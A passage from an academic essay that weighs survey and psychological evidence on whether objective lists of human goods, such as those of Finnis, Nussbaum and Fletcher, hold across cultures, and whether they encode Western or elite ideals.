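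The reply mostly succeeds, but some of its arguments are stronger than others. The argument about meaning and national income is weaker because it compares country averages, and meaning is one of the domains whose intercepts differed between countries in 2019. People in poorer countries may have more meaning in their lives, or they may just agree more readily that they understand their purpose. The arguments about age and childhood abuse are safer because they can use comparisons between people in the same country.

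Blanchflower also accuses the team of publishing the same results repeatedly. The team replies that its single-country papers collect findings otherwise scattered across dozens of online supplements, often more than 100 pages long. Either way, 100 papers that use one questionnaire are not 100 independent confirmations. VanderWeele and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that a badly worded question probably affects all 23 national samples and that reviews of the evidence should not give the study undue weight.

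### Changing the question

If the ranking of countries reflects how well their people live, a slightly different question should produce much the same ranking. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) tests this with data from the Global Flourishing Study, the Gallup World Poll and the World Values Survey, comparing the ladder question with one that asks how satisfied people are with life as a whole.

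In the Gallup World Poll, countries rank in nearly the same order on the two questions, with a rank correlation of 0.92. In the Global Flourishing Study, the correlation was only 0.59, although the same people answered both questions within a few minutes. The same 22 places have a correlation of 0.94 in the Gallup data, so the choice of countries doesn't explain the difference.

Egypt is the most striking case, ranking near the top for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, with means 2.7 points apart. Whichever rung Egyptians chose, their most common answer about satisfaction was 10. Among Tanzanians on the bottom rung, nearly half as many chose 10 for satisfaction as chose 0. It is hard to believe that everyone who chose the bottom rung and 10 thought their life was the worst possible and was completely satisfied with it. Some may have misunderstood one of the scales or answered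 almost at random. Interviewers in the Global Flourishing Study also told people to keep thinking of the ladder when they answered the satisfaction question, an unusual instruction that may have confused some of them.

The World Values Survey and the Global Flourishing Study ask about life satisfaction in similar words. Yet the survey's ranking of countries on that question correlates more strongly with the study's ranking for the ladder (0.75) than with its ranking for life satisfaction (0.56). So the difference in meaning between the two questions doesn't fully explain the problem, and the effect of the wording seems to depend on the survey and the country as well. This affects the flourishing index directly, because life satisfaction is one of its twelve questions.

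The same paper's results are more encouraging for research into which circumstances go with a good life. It estimates how 15 circumstances, including income, unemployment and marriage, relate to each of the two answers in each of the 22 places. Nearly all of the 330 pairs of estimates agree fairly well, and the clearest exception is gender in Tanzania. Even in Egypt, similar circumstances go with both answers. This is roughly what we would expect if the questions differed more in their intercepts than in their loadings. But the two sets of estimates are not completely independent, because the same people answered both questions by the same method, so a bias in the interviews could affect both.

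### Comparing reports with conditions

Evidence from outside the questionnaire might reveal whether people in a country rate everything a point too high or too low. *The Global Flourishing Study national report card* compares the twelve-question index with an index of seven objective national indicators. The correlation was 0.32 using data on individuals and 0.15 using country means. Japan came first on the objective index and last on the self-reported one. Indonesia came first on the self-reported index and sixteenth on the objective one.

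The figure for countries is very imprecise because it rests on so few. Even if these were a random sample of the world's countries, a correlation of 0.15 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. A weak correlation also has several possible explanations. The Japanese may be modest, or they may really lack goods that the objective indicators leave out, such as close friendships. They may also have a different ideal, since Hornsey and colleagues found that people in some cultures would not choose the top of the scale even in a perfect world.

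VanderWeele and colleagues argue that a habit of choosing the middle of the scale is not the only reason for Japan's low scores, because Japan also scores low on questions with just two possible answers. That rules out a simple preference for 5, but modesty can affect answers to yes-or-no questions too.

Answers about health are easier to check than answers about meaning, and there are fairly strong signs that people in different countries report the same health differently. After weighting for age and sex, the Cambodian clothing workers studied by Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues rated their health about 1.6 points higher than the Americans did. Yet at age 60 Cambodians could expect 10.5 more years of healthy life, compared with 18.1 for Americans. Factory workers are probably healthier than other Cambodians, but the researchers suspect that people's ideals of health and their contact with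 doctors also affect the answers.

On an objective-list theory, people may be doing better or worse than they report, so researchers could fully establish scalar invariance and still have measured only how well people think they are doing.

### What to ask for

Anyone who claims that flourishing has the same structure everywhere should say which level of invariance they mean. If they mean only that answers about happiness, health and friendship tend to go together, the evidence is already quite good. To justify ranking countries or giving money to those with the lowest scores, they need to show that the intercepts are equal and list any that had to vary before the model fitted. Authors often cite a high reliability coefficient for each country, but this shows only that people answer the twelve questions consistently.

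The test should also hold the interview method constant. Researchers could compare telephone answers among India, Kenya and the Philippines, and online answers between Poland and the United States, to see whether the networks become more alike. It would be better to assign a few hundred people in each country to an interview method at random. The result should then hold under a second wording of the main questions, ideally in a survey that a different team runs.

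Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone why a question produces odd results, so they need to ask people what they took it to mean. Zambelli and colleagues cite interviews that the study's researchers held in every country about some of the questions, including those on whether life is worthwhile and on giving up happiness now. People mostly understood these questions in comparable ways, with some variation. Similar interviews about the ladder and life satisfaction questions in Egypt and Tanzania would be especially useful.

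Finally, the questions should not all come from one list. Inner harmony, which came up so often in the answers that Delle Fave and colleagues collected, is not one of the six domains. The twelve questions could pass every test of invariance without revealing that omission, because the tests compare only the questions on the survey. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest adding questions for particular cultures. Researchers in Tamil Nadu, Lagos and Osaka could each write their own questions first. If people in all three places then answered the whole set, we could see whether the answers still fell into the same six domains.

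## Testing whether the goods benefit people everywhere

A survey that measured friendship equally well in Lagos and Osaka would show how much friendship people have in each place, but not whether it benefits them. To find out whether a good benefits people, researchers measure how much of it each person has and how well that person is faring, then check whether the two go together in every culture. They also need to know how much each person values the good, because friendship might benefit only people who want friends.

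The whole test fits into one equation:

faring = a + b × good + c × prizing + d × (good × prizing)

One more unit of the good then adds b + d × prizing to how well a person fares. If autonomy benefits only people who want it, this sum is about zero for those who don't prize it at all and rises the more a person prizes it. If autonomy benefits everyone, the sum is positive even for people who don't prize it, though it can still vary from person to person. Someone who thinks friendship is good for all can accept that people who care most about friends gain most from it, provided that those who care little also gain something. But the equation describes averages, so a positive result in every country wouldn't prove that nobody is worse off for having more of the good, just as a drug can help most patients and harm a few.

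Most of the research comes from psychologists who accept self-determination theory, according to which people need autonomy, competence and relatedness. Relatedness (feeling close to other people) resembles friendship, and competence (feeling effective) resembles achievement. Autonomy resembles Nussbaum's practical reason and Finnis's practical reasonableness.

### Satisfying events and satisfied needs

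In 2001 the psychologist Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared ten candidate needs. They asked people in the United States and South Korea to describe the most satisfying event in a recent period and rate how much each need had featured in it. In both countries the top four were self-esteem, autonomy, competence and relatedness. Popularity, money and luxury, physical thriving and a sense of meaning came lower. Autonomy, competence and relatedness were also among the four needs most closely associated with how people felt during the event. The pattern was much the same when the researchers changed the period or asked about unsatisfying events.

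This method favours goods that make for memorable occasions. Hardly anyone would describe having clean water as the most satisfying event of the month, but people without it fare badly. The method may also identify more than three needs. In later studies with the same design, people recalling their best moments often rated feeling moral at least as highly as the three needs. This mildly supports Fletcher's inclusion of virtue, although feeling moral is different from being virtuous.

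Louis Tay and Ed Diener covered far more of the world in 2011, using Gallup surveys from 123 countries. They examined needs including food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. In every region, people whose needs were met reported higher subjective well-being, which covers life satisfaction and pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Food and shelter mattered most for how people evaluated their lives, while social support and respect mattered most for pleasant feelings. Physical needs rank low when people recall good events, but they were more important in this sample, which included people who go hungry.

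Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, point out that neither Sheldon's team nor Tay and Diener checked whether their questions about needs meant the same thing in each country, or compared how strongly meeting those needs was linked to satisfaction in different cultures. Autonomy could go with satisfaction in both Denmark and Ghana, for example, but matter five times as much in Denmark.

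### People who care less about the good

Chen and colleagues tried to fill these gaps and also asked people how much they cared about each need. Their first study compared 324 Chinese secondary-school pupils with 359 Belgian psychology students. Their second surveyed 1,051 university students in the United States, Beijing, Flanders and Lima, using a new questionnaire that also asked about frustrated needs, such as feeling excluded or pressured. They developed the questionnaire on half of the students and tested the theory on the other half. They dropped questions that worked differently in one country until the scale reached the level of measurement invariance needed to compare relationships between measures across countries, though not average scores.

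The table shows how strongly each need is associated with each outcome, with the other two needs held constant. A figure of 0.42 means that people one standard deviation higher on the need were, on average, 0.42 standard deviations higher on the outcome. All columns are for satisfied needs except the last, which is for frustrated ones.

| Need | Self-esteem and few depressive symptoms (first study) | Life satisfaction (second study) | Vitality (second study) | Depressive symptoms (second study) |
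|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Competence | 0.41 | Not significant | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Autonomy, the need that critics most often call Western, is the only one with a significant link in every column. A model with the same links in every country fitted about as well as one that let them differ. This is good evidence against the idea that autonomy matters in Belgium but not at all in China. It is weaker evidence that autonomy matters equally across countries, because the second study tested the links on fewer than 150 people per country. With samples that small, researchers would often miss a difference of 0.2 between two countries' true correlations. In the first study, the three questions measuring autonomy in China also had a reliability of only 0.47, when researchers usually hope for at least 0.7.

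In the first study, the students rated how important each need was to them, and their ratings made no significant difference to the link between having the need satisfied and faring well. This is the most important result for objective lists. The estimates of d, in the last term of the equation, were 0.01 for autonomy, 0.05 for relatedness and −0.02 for competence. Chen and colleagues conclude that even people who value or desire a need less benefit from having it satisfied.

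But nearly everyone in the study probably valued autonomy. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated its importance at an average of 4.54 in Belgium and 4.38 in China, so a "low" rating may often have been a 4. We can't learn much about people who are indifferent to a good by comparing those who find it important with those who find it very important.

The second study instead measured how much students would like certain changes in their lives, such as others no longer putting pressure on them. Their ratings were lower and more varied than in the first study. For autonomy, d was 0.07 (p = 0.09), which implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.01 to 0.15. At the upper end, students whose desire was two standard deviations below average would gain 0.30 less from autonomy than average students, enough to cancel most of the links in the table. A low rating could also mean either that a student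 doesn't care about autonomy or that she already has enough, and students with more autonomy did want less change.

Some better evidence comes from people who don't care for a good. Chen and colleagues cite research by Carvallo and Gabriel on people with a dismissive attachment style, who avoid closeness and regard intimate relationships as fairly unimportant. These people still benefited from relatedness. Other psychologists ask people to make up stories about pictures, then use the stories to infer how strongly each person is drawn to achievement or company. In those studies, the strength of the motive affects how much people gain from the good, but people with a weak motive still gain something. The view that a good benefits everyone, though not equally, fits these findings better than either of the simpler views.

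All the participants in both of Chen's studies were still in education, and the authors include Ryan and Deci, who founded the theory. A poorer and less educated sample would be a harder test, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and so would a study by a team with no stake in the answer. The data were also collected at a single point in time, so the link could arise because cheerful people feel freer and closer to their friends. Diary studies help by following the same person over several days. They find that people tend to feel better on days when these needs are better satisfied, but the good mood could still come first. One study found that need frustration predicted a rise in bulimic symptoms over six months, while need satisfaction did not predict a change in them.

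### High satisfaction with little money

Students in Lima and Beijing resemble students in Belgium more than most people do. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) looked well beyond students in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*. They report 2,966 interviews with members of Indigenous peoples and local communities at 19 sites on five continents, who live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64 per cent of the households received any cash during the study, so the researchers estimated income from the market value of possessions.

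People at 19 sites rated their satisfaction with life at 6.8 out of 10 on average. Four sites averaged more than 8, although most of the sites had estimated annual incomes below $1,000 per person. In the Gallup World Poll, only countries with a GDP above $40,000 per person average more than 7.

Part of this contrast comes from differences in the questions. Gallup uses the ladder question, which produces lower scores than a question about satisfaction, by a full point in the most recent comparison. Some respondents also rarely use numerical scales in daily life, though communities where interviewers used visual aids gave similar answers, on average, to those where they didn't. After allowing for the one-point difference between the questions, the small societies still look far more satisfied than Gallup's figures for poor countries suggest.

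Richer households were slightly more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in satisfaction between people. Wealth and village together explained 35 per cent. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that social support, trust, freedom or time spent in nature may explain why villages differ. They didn't measure these at the sites, so the study supports leaving wealth off a list of basic goods but doesn't test which goods belong there.

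*Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, comes a little closer to testing whether the goods benefit people, because it asked them to explain their satisfaction ratings. Average satisfaction was only slightly above neutral, which is a reason not to romanticize the 19 sites. People in all three societies commonly cited health and, less often, social life. The other reasons varied. Satisfied people often gave no detailed reason, so an explanation that nobody mentioned may still be right.

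### Children whose mothers choose

In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that people in different cultures have different kinds of self. Someone with an independent self, which they considered typical of North America, sees herself as a separate person with her own traits and goals. Someone with an interdependent self, more typical of East Asia, sees herself as part of her relationships. Hernandez and Iyengar write that people with interdependent selves strive to fit in and meet their group's expectations rather than for autonomy or independence.

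This seems to be a claim about what people want, while self-determination theory is about what benefits them. Both could be true, just as children may not want vegetables that are good for them. Some psychologists also argue, with some evidence, that autonomy benefits people only where their culture values it. Chen and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Oishi and others in which satisfaction with oneself and one's freedom predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualistic countries than elsewhere.

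The best-known experiments on this question are by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. The blogger Ethan Zuckerman describes the first, which took place in San Francisco's Japantown, in his notes on a talk by Iyengar. Children solved anagrams using coloured markers. Some chose the anagrams and markers themselves, while others were told that the experimenter or their mother had chosen for them. Anglo-American children did best when they chose, while Asian-American children did best when their mothers had chosen. A second study replaced the adults with the children's peers. European-American children were again less motivated when somebody else made the choice, and Asian-American children were most motivated when people they trusted made it.

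So choosing for oneself isn't equally motivating for everyone, even within one American city. But the children's motivation to solve puzzles one afternoon is weak evidence of how well their lives were going. Children who choose also get puzzles they like, so part of the benefit of choosing could come from the puzzles themselves. That makes the Asian-American result more striking, because those children did better with puzzles they had not picked.

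Self-determination theorists reply that by autonomy they mean volition, not independence, a distinction that Chirkov and Ryan (2001) also draw. A girl who trusts her mother's judgement may be glad to do the puzzles her mother picked, and so act autonomously, while an American girl who feels that her mother is interfering does not. On this account, the experiments varied who chose, but the children's autonomy depended on whether they felt pushed.

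In *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and two colleagues tested the distinction with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They expected people in different cultures to embrace different practices, and asked participants how willingly they followed each one. In all four countries, people who acted more willingly tended to have higher well-being, whether the practices were individualist or collectivist. People also accepted practices that treat others as equals more readily than practices based on rank. Under the theory, a Korean son who willingly obeys his father can be fully autonomous, but the theory isn't neutral between all ways of life, because it implies that hierarchies tend to be harder to embrace.

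Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, distinguished between two meanings of autonomy in family decisions, independence and willingness. A teenager may decide alone because she wants to or because her parents refuse to help, and she may let her parents decide because she values their advice or because they threaten her. Studies of Chinese, Belgian and Greek teenagers have found that who decides can be measured separately from how willingly the teenager acts. Across this research, willingness is more consistently related to well-being than independence is.

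### Whether the reply rescues autonomy or redefines it

Ryan and Lynch distinguished autonomy from independence in 1989, two years before Markus and Kitayama's article. This suggests that self-determination theorists did not change the meaning of "autonomy" because independence turned out not to benefit everyone. Researchers can also test the distinction, since it implies that a Chinese teenager who is pressured into deciding alone will fare worse than one who defers willingly.

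The anagram experiments don't settle the question because they didn't record the children's reasons. If researchers infer from the children's success that they endorsed their mothers' choices, no result could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to ask the children beforehand how they felt about their mothers choosing, then check whether the answers predicted who did well. If the theory is right, an Asian-American child who resented her mother's choice should do badly. If she did well anyway, relying on family would seem to help in a way that volition doesn't explain.

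This reply narrows the good, though. Chen's team removed two questions from their scale because they worked badly in China. One asked whether people have "a real say" in what they do, and the other whether they feel free to do things their own way. The team suspected that the Chinese wording suggested independence. Removing the questions was reasonable for a scale of volition, but having a real say is much of what people mean when they demand control over their lives. So the evidence from the remaining questions can't show that everyone benefits from having a say, much less from making decisions alone.

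The results are useful to Finnis, because his practical reasonableness is close to volition. They are less useful to Nussbaum, because the woman in the earlier example who embraced a marriage she could not have refused might score high on every question about volition. Anyone who wants to include the freedom to refuse in a list needs evidence about that freedom, or a moral argument for it.

### Satisfaction as the judge

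So far, "faring well" has mostly meant that people say they are satisfied, energetic or free of depression. This raises a problem with the questionnaires and a philosophical one.

The questionnaires may measure nearly the same thing as both the good and its outcome. In Chen's second study, people rated whether their decisions reflected what they really wanted, and then how satisfied they were with their lives. Doing what one really wants is already a large part of being satisfied. In the first study, the measure of competence included confidence that one can complete difficult tasks, and the outcome included self-esteem. Part of the 0.41 association for competence may therefore come from measuring confidence twice.

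Definitions can create the same overlap. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe autonomy as a way of functioning, not just a feeling, in which a person acts with awareness and can draw on her vitality. If vitality is part of autonomy, a study that uses vitality as an outcome is bound to find a link. Ryan and Deci criticised other psychologists for including good relationships in the definition of well-being, and the same criticism applies to their own definition of autonomy. Outcomes that don't come from the same questionnaire, such as sleep records or a friend's description of the person, would give a cleaner test.

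These questionnaires also record how people feel about their goods, and people may be wrong about whether they have them. A man whose friends laugh at him behind his back might score 5 out of 5 for closeness. On Fletcher's list, he lacks a benefit he believes he has. To test friendship itself rather than the feeling of having friends, researchers need to ask the friends too.

Even if better studies removed all these difficulties and showed that friendship makes people more satisfied in every society, including people who never wanted friends, a hedonist could accept every finding and say that friendship is good only as a reliable cause of pleasure. Alkire (2008), in *Choosing Dimensions*, imagines a poor village whose people think that good cricketers become more productive and sociable workers. If they were right, a survey of poverty might sensibly record cricket skills, though nobody would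 have shown that cricket is valuable in itself. Friendship, too, might be valuable only for its effects, and these studies could not rule that out.

A link between friendship and satisfaction is about equally likely whether friendship is only a means to happiness or is also good in itself. The likelihood ratio described earlier is therefore close to one, and the finding hardly changes the odds between these two views. It is much better evidence against a third view, that friends do nothing at all for people in some cultures.

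Comparing people who prize a good with people who don't has a similar weakness. A desire theorist can explain why people benefit from a good they don't prize, since nearly everybody wants to be happy. If friends make an unsociable man happier, the theorist can say that he got something he wanted in a way he hadn't considered. To count against desire theory, the good would have to benefit someone without giving him anything else he wants, and a satisfaction score can't show that.

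An objective-list theorist may also deny that satisfaction settles whether something is good for a person. A widow who discovers that her husband had a second family knows more about her own life and is less satisfied with it. Finnis could reasonably say that the knowledge is good for her in one respect, even if the discovery makes her life worse overall. But then he can't treat studies in which knowledge raises satisfaction as strong support for his list, because he would have explained away the opposite result. Fletcher is in a slightly better position because happiness is on his list. For him, a link between friendship and happiness shows that one listed good brings another. This helps in deciding what to promote, but leaves open whether friendship would still belong on the list if it brought no happiness.

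Researchers might learn more from people who have lived both with and without a good. Some people move from close villages to anonymous cities, or leave controlling families and later have the chance to return. Researchers could ask them which life they would choose, and whether they would still choose it if they expected to be no happier. If people in very different societies were willing to give up some satisfaction to keep their friends or their freedom to refuse, it would be hard to say that they valued these things only for the satisfaction they bring. Their judgement would rest on experience of both lives, though they could still be mistaken about what is good for them.

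## Judging whether a list encodes Western or elite ideals

People who have lived both with and without a good could also help to settle whether a list merely records its authors' ideals. Those who make this complaint may be raising any of four objections, which need different evidence. They may mean that Finnis, Nussbaum and Fletcher have spent their careers at Western universities, that Nussbaum's list favours people who like to plan their own lives, that none of the lists mentions ancestors, or that nobody asked most of the people the lists apply to.

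| Objection | What critics allege | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The authors' upbringing and training explain their lists. | Signs that people with this background would favour the items even if the items did nobody any good. |
| Content | Some items are ideals of one culture or class, such as individual choice, literacy or high culture. | People who understand an item and have had the chance to live with it, but still reject it or do no better for it. |
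| Omission | The list lacks goods that people elsewhere consider central. | A good that is neither a form of a listed item nor just a means to one. |
| Authority | The authors speak for people they have not heard. | A record of whom the authors consulted, and of objections they dismissed or misunderstood. |

An objection to who was consulted can succeed even when an objection to the list's contents fails, and vice versa. An author who consulted nobody might still get the list right, and a committee with a member from every country might leave out something important.

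### Where the authors' intuitions come from

The simplest version of the origin objection commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting an idea because of its source. An idea that originated in one place can still be true everywhere, as the germ theory of disease is.

The stronger version is a debunking argument, which aims to show that someone has no good evidence for a belief, not that the belief is false. Suppose a philosopher's parents and teachers taught her to admire people who think for themselves, and she would admire them even if thinking for oneself did no one any good. She would then be about equally likely to have the intuition that an independent life is better whether or not independence is a basic good, so her intuition should hardly change anybody's mind either way.

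A social explanation of a belief does not by itself debunk it. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer because somebody told them, but nobody would have told them if researchers had found no link. A critic has to show that people's upbringing would have produced the belief even if it were false. This is fairly plausible for the belief that knowledge and autonomy are basic goods. Universities select people who enjoy learning and like to work on problems they choose themselves, and people tend to think well of what they are good at.

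Agreement among such people adds little evidence. Suppose a philosopher has a 0.9 chance of judging that autonomy improves a life if it does, and a 0.8 chance if it doesn't. One judgement moves even odds that autonomy improves a life to 1.125 to one. Ten independent judgements would move them to about 3.2 to one, since 1.125 to the power of 10 is about 3.2. But if all ten philosophers would make the same mistake for the same reason, the other nine add almost nothing to the first. Galton's problem applies here too, because philosophy departments, like neighbouring societies, may not be independent of one another.

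Upbringing can also explain the critics' intuitions. Many critics work in the same countries as the people who write the lists, at universities where students learn to distrust universal claims and to respect other cultures. If a social explanation were enough to discredit an intuition, it would also discredit the intuition that imposing one's ideals on other people is wrong, and the charge of parochialism would be much weaker.

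Fletcher's list is the most open to the charge of encoding Western or elite ideals, because he relies on considered judgements about imagined lives, whereas Finnis draws on an anthropological survey and Nussbaum on conversations in India. When Fletcher compares two people who differ only in self-respect and judges one of them better off, a critic can ask whether someone brought up to prize humility would agree. But his list leaves out knowledge, beauty and autonomy, which we would expect someone with an academic upbringing to include. Rice uses a similar method and includes two of those three, so their shared training evidently doesn't determine the whole list.

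The debunking argument also weakens some of Fletcher's items more than others. The ethnographic record supports friendship, and nearly all the South Africans in the 2001 survey accepted self-respect as basic. There is much less evidence for virtue. Researchers could ask people in Kenya and Japan, with and without a university education, to compare Fletcher's own pairs of lives. If their judgements varied with schooling for self-respect but not for friendship, we would know to discount his intuitions about self-respect.

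The origin objection therefore partly succeeds. An item supported only by a philosopher's intuition has weak support. That is a reason to look for better evidence, but it isn't a reason to remove the item.

### Choice and literacy in Nussbaum's list

In *Feminism and International Development*, Nussbaum openly calls her approach "fully universal" and argues at length that it need not be imperialistic. Many philosophers don't make such a claim openly. *Political Morality and Culture*, a review essay about her work, criticizes philosophers for typically assuming, without argument, that their conception of justice can be universal.

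According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that after years of cross-cultural discussion Nussbaum still had much the same intellectualised, Aristotelian list she started with. Frances Stewart, who studies development, thought the list reflected the values of a typical American liberal. Three parts of Nussbaum's wording are especially open to this complaint: producing works "of one's own choice", an education that includes literacy and basic mathematics and science, and critical reflection about planning one's life.

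Okin is right that the items have hardly changed. Nussbaum's 2000 list included being able to search for the meaning of life, which she had dropped by 2003, but most of the list stayed the same. Her account of the list's purpose changed much more. Gasper (2003), in *Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach in Perspective*, says her early papers had a combative, Northern, "top table" feel. He thinks this had considerably declined by 2000, after she made field visits to India, adopted Rawls's political liberalism and confined herself to a decent social minimum.

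A list may survive years of discussion because it is right or because its author ignored objections. To tell which, we would need to know what objections people raised. If Indian women had repeatedly asked Nussbaum to remove critical reflection from her list and she had kept it, the list's stability would count against her. If nobody raised the matter, the list's stability shows very little.

Literacy is the clearest case of an item tied to particular circumstances. Nussbaum includes it in the education that lets people think in a "truly human" way. Taken literally, this implies that most people who have ever lived did not think in a truly human way, including nearly everyone who first heard the *Iliad*. She can't mean this, since she denies that lacking one of the capabilities makes a life less than human. Literacy is easier to defend as something people need in a state with written laws.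 A woman who cannot read has to trust someone else to read a land deed to her. That is a good reason for a government to teach her, but it makes reading a means, so it would not justify putting literacy on a list of basic goods.

Even when a government uses it, the word "education" leaves more undecided than it appears to. In *Who Secures Women's Capabilities in Martha Nussbaum's Quest for Social Justice?*, Basu asks whether an educated person is one who can read a newspaper, read a third-grade textbook, or exercise the rights of a citizen. She also asks what kind of education people who cannot read would value. Even if everyone in a survey accepts "education", their agreement doesn't resolve either question.

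It is harder to judge whether individual choice is a Western or elite ideal. Nussbaum agrees with Sen that people associate the word "rights" with the European Enlightenment, but that the ideas behind it have deep roots in many traditions. She adds that people in every culture ask what they are able to do and be. This is a good answer to objections about where these ideas came from, but it is less useful for showing that people across cultures value individual choice. An idea can have roots in a tradition in which few people ever held it, and a man who asks what he is able to do may be asking on his family's behalf.

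Nussbaum's better reply is that cultures are internally divided. Basu credits her with showing this through two Indian women whose different circumstances shape what custom means to them: Vasanti, a Rajput in Ahmedabad, and Jayamma, a poor lower-caste woman in Kerala. Nussbaum argues that a state that cites its culture as a reason not to guarantee education or health care often denies people, particularly women, the chance to find out what form of life they want. So a critic can't refute her by reporting that Indians don't value choice, because some do. Since Indians disagree, she also can't treat the women who agree with her as speaking for India.

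Nussbaum relies most on the claim that capabilities leave people free to live as they like. She criticises liberals such as John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz for treating autonomy as part of every valuable life, because this shows too little respect for people who prefer to live under a religious authority. A woman who believes women should be secluded could support the list for everyone and make little use of it herself. Nussbaum requires that people have certain basic opportunities and be able to leave such a life.

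This condition favours individual choice more than Nussbaum suggests. It is neutral about whether a woman stays in seclusion, but it gives the decision to her rather than her father. It also affects children, who have not yet chosen a way of life. Amish parents in Wisconsin refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, partly for fear that high school would draw them away from the community, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in the parents' favour. A state that insists on several more years of school so that children will have a real choice may end up with fewer Amish. Nussbaum can reasonably say that the children's interests matter more than the size of the community, but she would then be defending individual choice, not showing that the list is neutral about it.

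Stewart's comparison with American liberals needs qualifying. Nussbaum prefers the Indian Constitution, which states many rights as positive entitlements, to the reading of the US Constitution that treats rights mainly as limits on government interference. She also criticises the United States for recognising no fundamental right to health care. American liberals might agree with all of this, so it hardly refutes Stewart. But the Indian Constitution shows how hard it is to sort ideals into Western and non-Western. B. R. Ambedkar, who led its drafting, came from a caste that others treated as untouchable, and he had studied in New York and London.

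Other items on the list don't depend on an ideal of independence. Nussbaum reports that India had 92.7 women for every 100 men, and that girls there were dying in far greater numbers than boys. The girls who died lost something, whatever their families believed about a daughter's place. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 102.2 women for every 100 men. Sen used this ratio as his baseline, partly because a comparison with richer countries might have seemed inappropriate, and estimated that India was missing 36.7 million women.

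The content objection has to be judged item by item. It fails against life and health but succeeds against literacy as a basic good. It has some force against critical reflection on a plan of life, because a person may live sensibly by a custom she has never examined. Finnis's practical reasonableness is less open to the objection, since people can use their intelligence to decide whose judgement to follow.

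### Religion and marriage in Finnis's list

Because Finnis is a Catholic, his inclusion of religion and marriage as basic goods is bound to raise the suspicion that he has turned his own commitments into universal ones. His definition of religion partly answers that suspicion, because it allows agnostics who think about the origin of the universe to share in the good.

But Finnis's definition of religion still seems to come from a tradition in which religion is largely about a creator. A Japanese family may keep an altar for its dead and visit a shrine at New Year without having any view about how the universe began. By his definition, the family might share in the good of religion less than an atheist who reads cosmology, which most people would find odd. He could widen the definition to include ritual relations with ancestors and spirits, but then it would be less clear what the family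 has in common with an agnostic.

Some evidence supports Finnis's decision to include religion in some form. Sabina Alkire used his seven goods as prompts when groups discussed what they valued about development projects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in Pakistan even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material things. This is weaker evidence than if people had raised religion unprompted, but it suggests that secular philosophers may be parochial in leaving religion out.

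Marriage is harder to defend as a good that all cultures share. Some form of the committed union between a man and a woman that Finnis requires is extremely common, so it is not peculiar to Christians. But most societies that ethnographers have described allow a man more than one wife. Among the Na of south-west China, many people traditionally never married. Men visited their lovers at night, and children grew up in their mothers' households. In many countries, same-sex couples can now marry.

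Finnis could reply that a good may be universal even if some people lack it or pursue it badly, but he would need some reason to think that the Na and a loving couple of two women are missing a basic good. His definition closely follows his church's teaching, so he would very probably have found it compelling whether or not it was true, and the debunking argument applies fully. A broader item, such as sharing one's life with a partner or raising children with other people, would cover these cases. Finnis would not accept the change, because he thinks the union of a man and a woman is the good itself, not a local form of it.

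### Whether knowledge and achievement favour the educated

The criticism that a list encodes elite ideals is about class more than country. Professors in Delhi and Chicago may share ideals with each other that they don't share with the people who clean their offices.

Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, finds the charge of elitism somewhat obscure. If it means that objective well-being requires extraordinary ability, she thinks it is mistaken about objective theories in general. She thinks it applies only to objective-list theories, and only insofar as they make a high degree of intellectual or cultural achievement essential. Richard Arneson comes close to this when he describes a good life as including "significant achievement in art or culture or systematic scientific understanding". Aristotle went further, thinking that nobody would freely choose a life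 of manual labour.

Finnis's and Fletcher's lists are much less demanding. Finnis allows gossip to satisfy the desire for knowledge, and Fletcher's achievement requires only that a person succeed at something she aimed to do. A village midwife who left school at ten and has delivered 900 babies has achieved a great deal on Fletcher's list. On Finnis's original list, her gossip might count for more than her obstetrics, because she learned obstetrics to keep women alive and not for its own sake. Finnis corrects this by later including skilful performance in work.

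Turning the list into a measure can bring elitism back. Years of schooling, qualifications, prizes and books in the house are easy to count, but an index built from them would rank the midwife below a bored graduate, even though nothing in Fletcher's theory supports that. A simple check is to score a varied set of real lives before adopting an index. If people with degrees nearly always score highest, but their neighbours don't think they have the best lives, the measure is probably at fault.

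Badhwar requires autonomy (thinking for oneself about important matters) and what she calls reality-orientation, a disposition to seek the truth about those matters and live by it. She argues that everyone capable of well-being has these abilities to some extent. People have them unequally, but people are also born unequally cheerful, and nobody excludes happiness for that reason. This is a fair reply to the worry about ability, but the worry about culture remains, because thinking for oneself is what philosophers practise, and a farmer who trusts the village elders on important matters may not think his life lacks anything.

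The answers from Pakistan and South Africa also show that the educated aren't the only people who care about more than food and wages. The elitism objection works against high thresholds and narrow measures, but not against knowledge and achievement when a list describes them broadly enough to include the midwife's.

### Relationships in ubuntu ethics

To show that a list omits something, a critic has to name the missing good and explain why no existing item covers it. This may lead to a new item, a new reading of an old one, or the more radical claim that individuals are not the only ones who benefit.

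Charles Gore makes this more radical kind of criticism of Sen. He argues that people may value "irreducibly social" goods, such as a shared language, which nobody can have alone and which we can't describe as a property of one person. Sen answers that the value of such goods depends on the reflective choices of the people concerned. On this view, if the speakers of a minority language would rather stop using it, the language has no claim of its own. According to *Sex and Social Justice*, a London Review of Books review of two of Nussbaum's books, she similarly holds that a person's dignity and well-being trump the desires of any group that person belongs to.

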